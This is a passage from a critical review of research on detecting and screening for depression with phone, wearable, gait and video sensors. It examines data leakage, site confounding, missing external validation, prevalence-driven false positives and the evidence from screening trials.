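The link with current symptoms was far weaker. An extra standard deviation of daily steps, or roughly 3,000, was associated with a BDI score 0.06 points lower. Changing one answer on the form by one level moves the score by a whole point. Over a week, an extra standard deviation was associated with a score 0.29 points lower. These figures show a very weak link that was statistically detectable because of the large number of measurements, although Refisch and colleagues conclude that there is "a strong link" between activity and milder symptoms.

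The association between daily steps and depression that Refisch and colleagues report may partly reflect differences between people, since habitually active people tend to be less depressed. To isolate changes within a person, researchers subtract each person's average from the daily count, so that "more steps" means more than usual for that person. Refisch and colleagues don't describe doing this. Phones also count steps only when people carry them, so they may miss steps when someone spends a bad day at home and leaves the phone on a table.

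Refisch and colleagues also found that the activity of people with a history of depression varied less. In a given week, 41% stayed within one activity band (under 5,000 steps, 5,000 to 9,999, or more), compared with 28% of the controls. This might reflect a more rigid routine, as the researchers suggest. It could also follow from walking less, because a person who averages 3,500 steps needs 1,500 extra steps to leave the lowest band, while someone who averages 4,700 needs only about 300.

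Measuring activity before symptoms provides only limited evidence that activity affects them. In *Digital measures of activity and motivation impact depression*, a study of between 70 and 101 people, those who were more physically active had fewer symptoms both at the time and a week later. The researchers interpret this as a delayed benefit of activity. But low mood often lasts for weeks. If it keeps someone at home today and is still present a week later, today's step count will predict next week's mood without having affected it.

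### Eleven people for a year

Group averages may hide people for whom the sensors work well. If one person stops going out when depressed and another paces, the two changes would cancel out in the average. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* by building a separate model for each person.

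Fifteen adults with recurrent major depression in Frankfurt wore a smartwatch and carried a phone with a recording app for up to a year. Each evening they rated their low mood and loss of interest from 0 to 10 each, for a total of 0 to 20. Eleven provided enough ratings. The team computed 130 features from movement, sleep, heart rate, phone use and short voice recordings, and always trained its models on earlier days and tested them on later ones.

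An earlier preprint from the same trial, *Can 1-Year Smartphone and Wearable Data allow Individual-level Modeling*, reported the results against preset criteria. A model succeeded if it explained more than 30% of the variance in the later ratings or had an average error below one point. The linear models succeeded for none of the 11 people, and the random forests succeeded for one. The preprint concluded that a year of sensing did not identify valid indicators of severity.

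The journal paper is more positive. It replaces the planned criteria, which it describes as requiring both conditions, with an easier comparison because nobody had met them. A model had to predict better than the person's average rating in the training period. Linear models passed for 8 of the 11 people, and random forests passed for a slightly different group of 8.

Schreynemackers and colleagues are open about changing the test, and the original target, an average error below one point out of 20, was hard to meet with a wristwatch. But they chose the new test after seeing the results of the old one, and the gains were mostly tiny. The linear model reduced the average error by no more than 0.1 points for half of the eight people, and by more than 0.25 points for only two.

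The new comparison is also easy to beat for reasons unrelated to the sensors. If someone's mood slowly improves over the year, the average of the first months predicts the later ones poorly, and any model that follows the trend will do better. The models could follow it because their inputs included the number of days since the start. The training average was an especially poor predictor for the person with the largest gain, 1.23 points. A fairer comparison would be a model that uses the date and the person's recent ratings but no sensor data.

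The p-values are probably too small as well. The team tested each model on up to 50 periods and resampled these as if they were independent, but many periods include the same days from the same person.

The most useful kind of sensor data varied from person to person, with heart rate mattering more for some and app use for others. For four people, gaps in the data noticeably improved the linear models. A person who stops wearing the watch may be having a bad week, so discarding incomplete days can throw away information. A clinic would need to interpret gaps carefully, because a flat battery also causes them.

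The study has too few people to estimate how common predictable patients are. Even if we accept the easier test, the 95% interval around 8 of 11 runs from 43% to 90%. Other studies include more people but follow them less closely. *Group, Subgroup and Person‐Specific Longitudinal Associations Between Physical Activity and Affect* includes 300 people, 79 of them with a current depressive or anxiety disorder, but has only about 66 mood ratings from each person.

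*The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* reports that more than 4,000 people provided up to 12 months of iPhone and Apple Watch data, along with questionnaires and interview-based ratings. The study may have enough participants to set aside a large test group, and may last long enough to see some of them become depressed and recover. The first results describe how symptoms changed and how many people kept taking part.

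### Following patients who already have a diagnosis

Daily recording may be more useful after a diagnosis of depression than before one. A 2026 study in JAMA Psychiatry, for example, examined relapse in 93 patients in remission. Unlike in screening, the clinic already knows that these patients have had depression. Relapse is also common enough among them that a warning is more likely to be correct than it would be in screening.

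*Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* (Kim, Bein and colleagues, 2026) used phones to track how active older adults with depression were during therapy. Such therapy aims partly to reduce inactivity, so a step count can be useful even if it is a poor measure of mood. A therapist can see whether a patient who planned to go out more did so.

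In both settings, the clinic can compare patients with their own earlier recordings. A drop from 8,000 steps to 3,000 is more informative than a count of 3,000 from a patient with no earlier recordings. But people who come in for screening usually have no recording from a time when they were known to be well.

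## Whether accuracy holds in new populations

A clinic will use a classifier on people its developers never recruited, who may walk on a different floor and wear a different sensor. Most studies of depression and movement report only an internal test, in which researchers recruit one group, train the classifier on part of it and test it on the rest. This doesn't test whether accuracy holds in a new population or setting. Cross-validation is also internal, even when it keeps all of a person's recordings in the same fold, because all participants came from the same recruitment and wore the same device.

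Temporal validation tests a classifier on data collected after the training data, usually at the same site. It can show that the classifier depended on one season or one version of a sensor's firmware. In external validation, researchers test the finished classifier, with its scaling and threshold fixed, on data from another site, population or device. Merging two hospitals' data and splitting the patients at random isn't external validation, because the classifier then trains on data from both hospitals.

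By December 2026, four literature searches across PubMed, preprints and the open web had found no external validation of any depression classifier based on a gait test. The searches may have missed a study, but the gait classifiers described so far, including those of Boolani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, were each developed with data from a single group of people.

Research on Parkinson's disease is only slightly further ahead. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* (Yang, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) reports a multicentre validation of a model for freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step forward. But *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found that only two of 40 gait and balance studies included external validation. The median accuracy across all 40 was 96.1%.

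For depression, then, the evidence on new populations comes from other ways of recording movement.

### A wrist monitor in a second cohort

In *Screening for Depression in Daily Life*, Minaeva, Riese and colleagues (2020) externally validated a model for detecting depression. They fitted it to data from 43 depressed and 82 non-depressed Dutch adults who had worn a wrist monitor for 14 days. They then applied it to 27 depressed and 27 non-depressed people from another Dutch study, who had worn a different monitor for 30 days. Both studies diagnosed depression with the CIDI interview. The model used a person's average activity, the time of day when activity peaked, and age, gender and education.

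The AUC was 0.790 in the first group and 0.648 in the second. The second group had only 54 people, so the 95% interval for its AUC runs from about 0.50 to 0.80 by a standard approximation. The true drop could be much larger than the observed one or close to zero.

Some of the drop may have little to do with movement. The second study matched its depressed and non-depressed participants. If it matched them on age and gender, those two predictors could no longer help distinguish the two groups. But its depressed participants had severe symptoms on average, while those in the first study had moderate symptoms, which should have made depression easier to detect in the second study.

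The two monitors also measured activity in different units, so the researchers standardised both measures. If they did this separately in each study, they needed the new group's average and spread before the model could score anyone in it. A clinic could do the same only after recording many of its own patients, and its average would depend on how many of them were depressed.

The same participants had answered short questions about sadness, energy, appetite and other symptoms several times a day on a phone or electronic diary. A model based on these answers had an AUC of 0.991 in the first group and 0.891 in the second. Adding the wrist monitor raised the AUC in the second group only to 0.892. This isn't surprising, since the diary asks about the symptoms that define depression, but it means a monitor is mainly of interest for people who won't or can't keep a diary.

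### Head movement in three countries

Renz's hearing-aid classifier relied mostly on how still people held their heads while talking. Gahalawat, Bilalpur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Validity of Head Motion Patterns as Generalisable Depression Biomarkers*, tested a similar idea on video from Germany (the AVEC dataset), the United States (Pitt) and Australia (Blackdog). They split each recording into five-second segments, identified 16 typical head movements among the healthy or least depressed people, and measured how much everyone's movements differed from these.

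The researchers trained classifiers on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. Some of these tests were only partly external, because the 16 typical movements came from the test dataset. The right-hand column below gives the best accuracy when both the typical movements and the classifier came from outside the test dataset.

| Tested on | People | Videos | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two |
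|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC | 82 | 150 | 93% | 54% |
| Pitt | 49 | 148 | 79% | 68% |
| Blackdog | 90 | 90 | 70% | 53% |

The 68% for Pitt is probably worse than a classifier would get by giving every video the more common label, and 79% is probably only slightly better. In one test that used Pitt for both training and testing, the accuracy was 0.77, the weighted precision 0.61 and the weighted F1 score 0.67. If 77% of the videos had the more common label, a classifier that always chose it would get almost exactly these figures.

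An earlier team's head-pose classifier did even worse in the same kind of test. When trained on AVEC and Blackdog and tested on Pitt, it had an average recall of 0.29, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Movements associated with depression in the training videos seem to have been associated with its absence in Pitt.

The datasets define their groups differently, which may explain part of this. Everyone in Pitt had joined a trial of depression treatment, and "low-depressed" means a patient in remission. Blackdog's comparison group had no history of mental illness. The tasks also differed: AVEC participants followed instructions on a screen, while the others talked to an interviewer. The same-dataset accuracies could also be too high. Some people appear in several AVEC and Pitt videos, which makes subject leakage possible, and Blackdog, which has one video per person, had the lowest same-dataset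 accuracy.

Gahalawat and colleagues conclude that their features generalise better than raw head positions and facial movements. Their comparisons mostly support that, but scores of 53% or 54% are too low to be useful for screening.

### Phones and fitness trackers

The best-known test of phone and wearable models uses GLOBEM, a public collection of phone and Fitbit data from students at the University of Washington. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran 18 algorithms on it and concluded that none yet transferred well enough between datasets (*GLOBEM Dataset*, 2022). According to *PULSE* (2026), many of the cross-dataset results were near chance.

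GLOBEM also shows that a later test at the same place can mislead when some people are in both the training and test data. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) describes how models trained on one year's students did worse on the next year's, but improved when some students took part in both years. The models may have improved by recognising those students, which wouldn't help with new ones. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) calls the four yearly groups independent, although their 704 sets of records come from 497 people.

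In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining datasets improves prediction. They used phone data from 61 people with schizophrenia or a related psychosis and 48 university students to predict self-rated sleep quality and stress, not depression. Models trained on both groups were more likely to beat a simple average than models trained on one group were.

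That result is encouraging, but each test left out only one person, so the combined model had still trained on other people from the same study. The team also had to discard much of the data because the two phone apps recorded different things. For example, one app's separate counts of walking and running were all zero, so the researchers could compare only total time on foot.

Researchers have since begun to interpret sensor data with large language models instead of a classifier trained on one dataset. Two papers on such systems, *PULSE* and *OAK-Mind* (2026), still describe transfer to new groups as unsolved. *PULSE* also cites a study in which mood predictions were weak across countries but could be much stronger when researchers adapted the model to each country. A clinic might therefore need local training data, including diagnoses, before using such a tool.

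### When the classifier can recognise the clinic

*Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients in Trier, Germany. Everyone wore the same model of Garmin watch, and the researchers used each person's steps, sleep and heart rate over two weeks. They counted anyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. Their model, trained on 70% of the participants, had an AUC of 0.82 on the other 85.

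Of the 95 outpatients, 82 were above the cut-off, compared with 47 of the 187 students. A rule that labels every outpatient depressed and every student healthy would therefore classify most participants correctly without any data from the watch. Hehlmann and colleagues tested such a rule, and the counts below come from their confusion matrices.

| Model | Depressed people flagged (of 37) | Others not flagged (of 48) | Correct (of 85) | AUC |
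|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sample the person came from | 24 | 44 | 68 | 0.78 |
| Watch only | 27 | 40 | 67 | 0.82 |
| Both | 26 | 43 | 69 | 0.85 |

These counts give the watch model a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%. The paper swaps the two figures, and its discussion favorably describes the model as better at identifying depressed people than healthy ones.

It helps to see where an AUC of 0.78 comes from when a model contains no information about individuals. The test group has 37 × 48 = 1,776 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person. In 24 × 44 = 1,056 of them, the depressed person is an outpatient and the other a student, so the sample rule ranks the pair correctly. In 668 pairs both people come from the same sample, which counts as half right. The rule gets the remaining 52 wrong. The AUC is

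(1,056 + 668 / 2) / 1,776 = 0.78

Suppose the watch data perfectly identified which sample each person came from, and the model ranked every outpatient above every student. The model would then need an AUC of only 0.60 within the samples to reach 0.82 overall. It could therefore be quite poor at telling depressed students from other students and still have the same overall AUC.

The watch data do seem to show which sample a person came from. The depressed group woke at about 7:15 on average and the others at about 8:30, which could simply reflect a difference between outpatients and students. The average bedtime for the non-depressed group is 750 minutes after midnight, or 12:30 pm, probably because the software counted 11 pm as 1,380 minutes and 1 am as 60. If so, the average mostly reflects how often a person fell asleep before midnight, and students and working adults may well differ in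 that too.

Age could also have helped the classifier tell the groups apart. The outpatients averaged 30 years and the students 24, despite the researchers' attempt to match them. When the researchers adjusted the watch data for age, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They call this a slight decrease, but the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 18% to 29%.

Hehlmann and colleagues' best evidence that the watch added something is that the AUC rose from 0.78 with sample membership alone to 0.85 when they added the watch data. If the combined model also ranked all outpatients above all students, its AUC within the samples would be about 0.68, which is plausible for a real signal. However, that estimate depends heavily on 13 depressed students, and the combined model classified just one more person correctly than sample membership alone.

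They also report a permutation test with a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The test doesn't help answer this question, because shuffling the labels across everyone also breaks the link between sample and depression. A model that recognised only which sample a person came from would therefore still get a low p-value. Shuffling the labels separately within each sample would keep that link, so the real model would have to use something other than sample differences to outperform the shuffled ones.

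Other checks are just as easy. Researchers can train a second classifier to predict which sample each person came from, to find out how much the sensor data reveal about it. They should also report the AUC separately for each sample. The most convincing test is to train on one site and test on the other. Hehlmann and colleagues say that the uneven distribution of depression limited their ability to do this, since only 13 outpatients scored below 10. (The interviews had diagnosed a depressive disorder in those 13 as well, so "non-depressed" is a doubtful label for them.)

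The preprint of *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* gives as its main limitation the risk that the models tell the groups apart instead of detecting depression. The journal version is less direct, but it reports that the models relied heavily on differences between the samples. A better design would recruit depressed and non-depressed people in similar proportions at every site. This matters even more for gait studies than for watch studies, because participants at each clinic walk in a different corridor.

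### Age, sex, ethnicity and walking aids

A classifier can be accurate overall but work badly for a particular group. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* trained models on 195 depressed people and tested them on 50 others from the same study. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about mood and motivation, but their performance varied with demographics and depression severity.

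Few studies are large enough to measure such differences. Only about 18% of Hehlmann and colleagues' participants were men, so the test group would have included about seven depressed men. If the model correctly identified five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 36% to 92%.

A classifier can also rank people equally well in two groups, giving the same AUC, but produce far more false positives in one of them. Suppose a clinic sets a walking-speed threshold that flags the slowest 10% of its non-depressed younger patients. If older patients walk one standard deviation slower on average, the same threshold flags 39% of the non-depressed ones, even though the AUC could be identical in both age groups. Researchers therefore need to report sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold the clinic will use.

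Data from older people are limited. *Machine learning applications across living environments, activity behaviors, and mental health* describes a South Korean model for people aged 65 to 94 who lived alone. The model used a wrist monitor and repeated questions. It was trained on 30 people and tested on 17, with no external validation.

There is even less evidence on ethnicity. Hehlmann and colleagues did not collect immigration history, and they warn that optical heart-rate sensors may lose more data or accuracy on some skin tones. Accelerometers don't have that problem, but a classifier can still fail in a group that was rare in its training data. Recruitment can be uneven across studies. In the two that Adler and colleagues combined, 18 of the 61 people with psychosis were African American, compared with two of the 48 students.

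Walking aids could make a gait test unreliable. Lui and Mobbs list assistive devices among the factors that can change mobility measures when health has not changed. A person pushing a walking frame has almost no arm swing, and reduced arm swing is the most consistent sign of depression in the camera studies. A classifier that relies on arm swing might therefore flag nearly every frame user. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients used frames and five of those 50 were depressed, flagging all 50 would produce 45 false alarms. People who can't walk would need a different test. Excluding both groups from screening could miss cases of depression, because disability and depression often occur together.

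### What the systematic reviews found

*The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 132 studies with 57,852 participants. Only 22 studies were similar enough to combine. In five of these, with 462 people, depressed participants' activity counts were 0.71 standard deviations lower than controls' (95% interval 0.09 to 1.33). Step counts did not differ significantly in three studies, whose results varied widely.

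A clinic needs the prediction interval, which describes where the effect in a new setting is likely to fall, rather than the confidence interval, which describes the average effect across studies. For activity counts, the prediction interval ran from 2.18 standard deviations lower in depressed people to 0.71 higher. Using the earlier conversion from d to AUC, the average effect corresponds to an AUC of 0.69, but the AUC in a new clinic could be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.31, and 0.31 would mean that depressed patients were more active on average. The reviewers rated the certainty of the activity result as low.

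They also rated whether the people in each study resembled those a clinic would test, and had serious concerns about 28 of 59 diagnostic studies. Such ratings depend partly on judgement. A 2022 study by Espino-Salinas and colleagues received a poor rating and a 2020 study by Jakobsen and colleagues a good one, although both analysed the same 55 people from the Depresjon dataset.

Meta-analyses of classifiers give far more optimistic results. A 2023 meta-analysis by Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues pooled a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 93% for wearable AI, but half of its studies had 55 participants or fewer. In *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%, with an AUC of 0.96. They used only internal tests, and they call the scarcity of external validation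 a critical barrier to clinical use.

The analysis lists 11 of its 16 studies as using the Depresjon dataset, and nine as having the same 55 participants. If those people are counted only once, the 14 studies on detecting depression include at most about 400 different people. The analysis also treats several algorithms from one study as separate datasets, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow, and it pools the results of Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues and Zanella-Calzada and colleagues despite the leakage described earlier.

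The Depresjon dataset can't fully explain the high pooled accuracy, because accuracy was even higher in studies that collected their own data. But none of those detection studies had more than 86 participants. *Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment* reviewed a similar literature and did not pool the results because the studies differed too much for an average to be meaningful, which seems the wiser choice.

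Reviewers often judge such studies with PROBAST, a set of questions about a prediction model's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A single "no" can put any of these four areas at high risk of bias. The newer version, PROBAST+AI, rates how researchers developed a model separately from how they evaluated it. Liu and colleagues used it and rated 10 of the 16 studies as low risk for development and six for evaluation. They called the general quality acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the leakage in studies they included. By contrast, the Parkinson's review rated all 40 of its gait and balance studies as high risk.

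*Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* applied the original PROBAST to 48 papers and traced the problems it found mostly to small and uniform samples, noisy or missing sensor data, and self-reported labels. A clinician who reads that a study had a low risk of bias should still check how the study split its data.

The most thorough audit covers studies of recorded interviews rather than wearables. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) assessed 66 papers that predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 interviews with audio, video and transcripts. Five papers met minimal standards of reproducibility, such as explaining how the researchers had divided the data. The other 61 may contain sound results, but they give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Only 20 of the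 66 reported results on a separate test set, and at least six had subject leakage.

DAIC-WOZ also contains a shortcut much like the difference between two clinics. Models given only the interviewer's questions did as well as or better than models given the participant's answers. At least 28 of the 66 papers included the interviewer's words. When Danylenko and Unold trained their own model on the audio without those words and without leakage, it was off by an average of about five points on the 24-point scale. Several published models had similar errors, but predicting the average score for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

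### Whether accuracy falls as studies grow

Reported accuracy probably falls in larger studies, though the evidence is patchy. *OAK-Mind* cites research in which predictions of depression from phone location were substantially less accurate in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students. The wearable studies in the previous section show roughly the same pattern, although the wrist study of Hispanic and Latino adults reported good accuracy with more than a thousand people.

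More training data should make a classifier better, so when larger studies report lower accuracy, there must be another explanation. One is that luck and selective publication inflate the results of small studies, in which case the classifiers were never as accurate as reported. Another is that large studies tend to include more varied people, such as those with mild symptoms or other illnesses. In that case, a classifier from a small study may work in the narrow group it came from, such as students at one university, but fail elsewhere.

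The Depresjon studies seem to contradict this pattern unless one counts people rather than recordings. Jakobsen and colleagues used one sample per person, and their neural network had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 78%. Both figures are far below the 99% that Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues reported from thousands of segments.

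## Screening trials and the consequences of wrong results

Even if a gait classifier kept a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in a new clinic, most of the people it flagged would not be depressed, because only a small minority of the clinic's patients have depression.

Suppose 8% of patients are depressed. That is close to the 7.8% of American adults who had a major depressive episode in 2019, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), though fewer would be depressed on any one day. Of the 80 depressed patients in a group of 1,000, the classifier flags 64 and misses 16. It also flags 184 of the 920 who are not depressed. A clinician who follows up all 248 flags will find depression in 64 people, about one in four.

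| Where 1,000 people come from | Depressed | Found | Missed | Flagged wrongly | Flags that are right | Unflagged people who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice (8% depressed) | 80 | 64 | 16 | 184 | 26% | 2% |
| Specialist mental health clinic (30%) | 300 | 240 | 60 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| Study with equal groups (50%) | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 20% |

The 30% is roughly the share of patients with major depression at the adult sites of the DSM-5 field trials. In such a clinic most flags would be right, but one in ten unflagged patients would be depressed, so clinicians would still have to assess everyone. Specificity would probably be lower there, because the patients without depression have other conditions and take medications that affect movement. If it fell to 60%, fewer than half of the flags would be right.

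In general practice, the classifier would need a specificity of 93% before half of its flags were right.

### Against a free questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is free and takes about two minutes. The PHQ-2, which consists of the first two PHQ-9 questions, is even quicker. The US Preventive Services Task Force cites a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 67% for the PHQ-2 at a cut-off of 2. The next table applies each test to the same 1,000 adults in general practice, using the PHQ-9's accuracy as measured against semi-structured interviews.

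| Test | Found | Missed | Flagged wrongly | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor (80% and 80%) | 64 | 16 | 184 | 26% |
| PHQ-9 (85% and 85%) | 68 | 12 | 138 | 33% |
| PHQ-2 (91% and 67%) | 73 | 7 | 304 | 19% |
| Sensor, then PHQ-9 for those flagged | 54 | 26 | 28 | 66% |

Enkhbayar and colleagues propose the two-step version for their wrist monitor to avoid sending every flagged person to a specialist. The two steps together produce far fewer false positives than the PHQ-9 alone, but they miss more than twice as many depressed people. They also don't save time. Skipping the form for the 752 unflagged people saves about 25 hours, but 1,000 two-minute walks take 33 hours, not counting the time needed to put on the sensors. A wristband that people already wear would avoid that extra time.

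The last row assumes that the sensor and the questionnaire make unrelated errors. Both may wrongly flag someone who is tired or in pain, so more than 28 false positives would probably remain.

An accuracy of 80% is also optimistic. The wrist-monitor model that Minaeva and colleagues tested in a second cohort had an AUC of 0.648. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a threshold with 80% specificity would detect only about 30 of the 80 depressed people, and only one in seven of the people it flagged would be depressed.

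### Trials of telling people their result

Even a correct flag helps only if the clinician acts on it, the patient accepts treatment that works, and the patient would not have been recognised or have recovered without it. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* describes a World Health Organization study in 15 cities in which patients with unrecognised depression had milder symptoms to begin with and did no worse than those whose depression was recognised. It adds that later studies suggest a significant minority of people who might benefit from treatment go undetected.

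GET.FEEDBACK.GP, a German trial published in 2024, tested whether passing on a screening result helps. In 64 general practices, 8,129 patients completed an electronic PHQ-9 while waiting to see the doctor, and 1,030 screened positive. The researchers randomly assigned 1,027 people to three groups, in which the result went to nobody, only the doctor, or both doctor and patient. According to *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, staff handed over the results in closed envelopes before the consultation, and the doctor's letter warned that screening alone can't establish a diagnosis.

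After six months, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 4.15 points with no feedback, 4.19 with feedback to the doctor and 4.91 with feedback to both doctor and patient. Chance could explain differences of this size. The 95% interval for the largest difference, between feedback to both and no feedback, runs from a benefit of 1.6 points to a harm of 0.07, so a small benefit remains possible. About a quarter of the participants provided no six-month score.

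The group without feedback is the most useful for evaluating a sensor, because its members improved by more than four points although neither they nor their doctors had seen the result. People often see a doctor when they feel unusually bad and then get better, and some of these doctors may have noticed the depression without the result. A company that flagged patients, referred them and measured them again six months later would probably see a similar improvement even if its sensor had no effect.

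A trial like this can also miss a real benefit. Suppose half of the 64 depressed people whom the sensor flags get a treatment that lowers their scores by an extra four points. The average benefit across all 248 flagged people is then 32 × 4 / 248, or about half a point. GET.FEEDBACK.GP could not have detected a difference that small, because its margin of error was about 0.8 points. False positives therefore make a screening programme harder to evaluate as well as more expensive to run.

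DISCOVER, another German trial, is closer to how a screening app would be used because no clinician was involved. According to *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online, and 1,178 who screened positive and had no recent diagnosis or treatment entered the trial. They received standard feedback on their result, personalised feedback or no feedback. The main finding, as summarised in *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, was that automated feedback neither reduced the severity of depression nor led to sufficient care.

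Peter Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, wrote in a comment on GET.FEEDBACK.GP that screening can help only if patients who screen positive get effective treatment. That depends on doctors' skills and time and on access to specialists, none of which a more accurate test would provide.

### Why two task forces disagree

The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all adults for depression and concludes with moderate certainty that doing so has a moderate net benefit. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) strongly recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cut-off. Both accept that the PHQ-9 is reasonably accurate. They disagree mainly about which trials count as evidence that screening helps.

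The American panel counted 17 trials with 18,437 participants, 93% of whom were women. In eight of the trials, screening programmes reduced the odds of depression or significant symptoms at about six months by 40%. Average symptom severity did not clearly improve in the nine trials that reported it. Only four trials had an unscreened control group. Most of the programmes also included extra help with managing depression, so their results could come from that help instead of the screening.

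The Canadian panel excluded trials in which only the screened group got extra care. Beck, Hamel and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for depression among the general adult population and in women*, the review behind the guideline, required researchers to randomise people before screening them and to offer both groups similar treatment. Three trials qualified:

- Among 1,001 people with acute coronary syndrome, screening made little or no difference to depression or quality of life after 18 months.
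- Among 1,412 people seeing a doctor about osteoarthritis, the screened group reported worse physical health at six months but not at three or twelve. Other outcomes showed no important difference.
- Among 462 new mothers in Hong Kong, 41% fewer in the screened group had possible depression six months after birth. The reviewers had serious concerns about this trial, including its cut-offs, selective reporting and the size of the effect.

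The Canadian rule is the better way to isolate the effect of screening, but it leaves very little evidence. None of the trials that meet it tested a typical mix of a family doctor's patients. GET.FEEDBACK.GP did, but it probably wouldn't meet the rule because it randomised people after they had filled in the form.

The task force's *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025) explains why the panel strongly recommends against screening despite having few trials and rating the certainty of the evidence as very low. The panel issues a strong recommendation against a new service when the service is sure to use important resources and nobody has shown a benefit. At a prevalence of 11%, the PHQ-9 would flag 22 of every 100 patients, 13 of them wrongly, in a country where mental health care is already hard to get. The American panel, by contrast, does not consider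 cost.

One reviewer of the Canadian draft, whose comments the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) published, objected that family doctors would not send most of these patients to a psychiatrist. That is a fair point, and it means each false positive uses far fewer resources. But if a doctor spends 15 minutes on each of the sensor's 184 false positives, that still comes to 46 hours for every 1,000 people screened.

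The evidence for screening looks stronger around childbirth. *Screening programs for common maternal mental health disorders among perinatal women* pooled ten trials with 9,009 participants and estimated that screening programmes reduce the rate of depression from 17.5% to 10.4%. In three trials, the share of women who sought treatment rose from 17% to 44%. *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* (Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless gives the Canadian panel's conditional recommendation against routine questionnaires.

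Neither national position is likely to change soon. According to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026), the American panel had not met for a year when the health secretary appointed half of its 16 members in September 2026. The Canadian government announced in March 2025 that it was pausing its panel's work, although guidelines already submitted for publication went ahead.

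The American recommendation to screen for depression gives little support for using wearable sensors. The trials behind it tested questionnaires, mostly combined with extra care, and a clinic could provide that care just as well after a PHQ-9 questionnaire as after a sensor reading. To justify the sensor, a trial would have to offer the same care to both groups and show that patients screened with the sensor did better than those screened with the questionnaire.

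### What wrong results can do

The 16 missed patients might take the result as proof that they are well and stop looking for help. None of the trials above measured this false reassurance. The figures in the first table could encourage it, because 98% of unflagged people in general practice aren't depressed. That is only 6 percentage points higher than the 92% among everyone tested there.

A walking test also can't reveal whether someone is thinking about suicide. The PHQ-9 asks about such thoughts directly, although a single question is a crude measure. A clinic that replaced the form with a sensor would lose that question. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of those who screened positive in the DISCOVER trial had had thoughts of death or self-harm on at least several days in the previous two weeks. For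 16%, the thoughts had occurred on more than half the days, and the website advised this group on getting urgent help.

It is less clear that asking everyone about suicide saves lives. The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. But it reports that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the previous year, so a clinic shouldn't give up the chance to ask without a good reason.

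Needless diagnosis and treatment are the most common objections to screening, and DISCOVER gives some reassurance about them. Interviewers reached 820 participants soon after the screening and found that 306 of them (37%) did not have major depression. Six months later, 35 people in this false-positive group (11%) reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout, and 64 (21%) had started a treatment used for depression. These rates were about the same whether or not people had received their screening result, so the feedback doesn't seem to have caused the diagnoses or treatments. Some people may also have needed the treatment for another condition.

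In the same analysis, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent a month after screening in 12.3% of people who received the standard message, compared with 6.4% of those who received no result. The personalised message had no clear effect, and by six months neither group differed clearly from the people without feedback. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 such comparisons without correcting for their number. If all 16 were independent and feedback had no effect, there would still be a 15% chance of at least one p-value as low as this one (0.01). The finding may well be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to let an app tell people they are depressed without also offering them support.

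Screening by gait carries a particular risk of mistaking a physical illness for depression, because Parkinson's disease or a bad back can slow a person in much the same way. If the result is "possible depression", a doctor may prescribe an antidepressant and look no further, which would delay the right diagnosis. The screening trials don't show how often this would happen, because they used questionnaires rather than motion sensors. A result such as "slower than usual, with little arm swing" would be safer, since it describes what the sensor measured without suggesting a cause.

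How software presents a result matters because people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. A clinician who accepted every flag in the general practice example would be wrong three times out of four. But after a run of false alarms, a busy clinician may start ignoring the flags, including the correct ones. Nobody can tell from an AUC which of these will happen. *Beyond Detection* took a more useful approach by showing mental health clinicians real phone-sensor data and asking how it might affect care.

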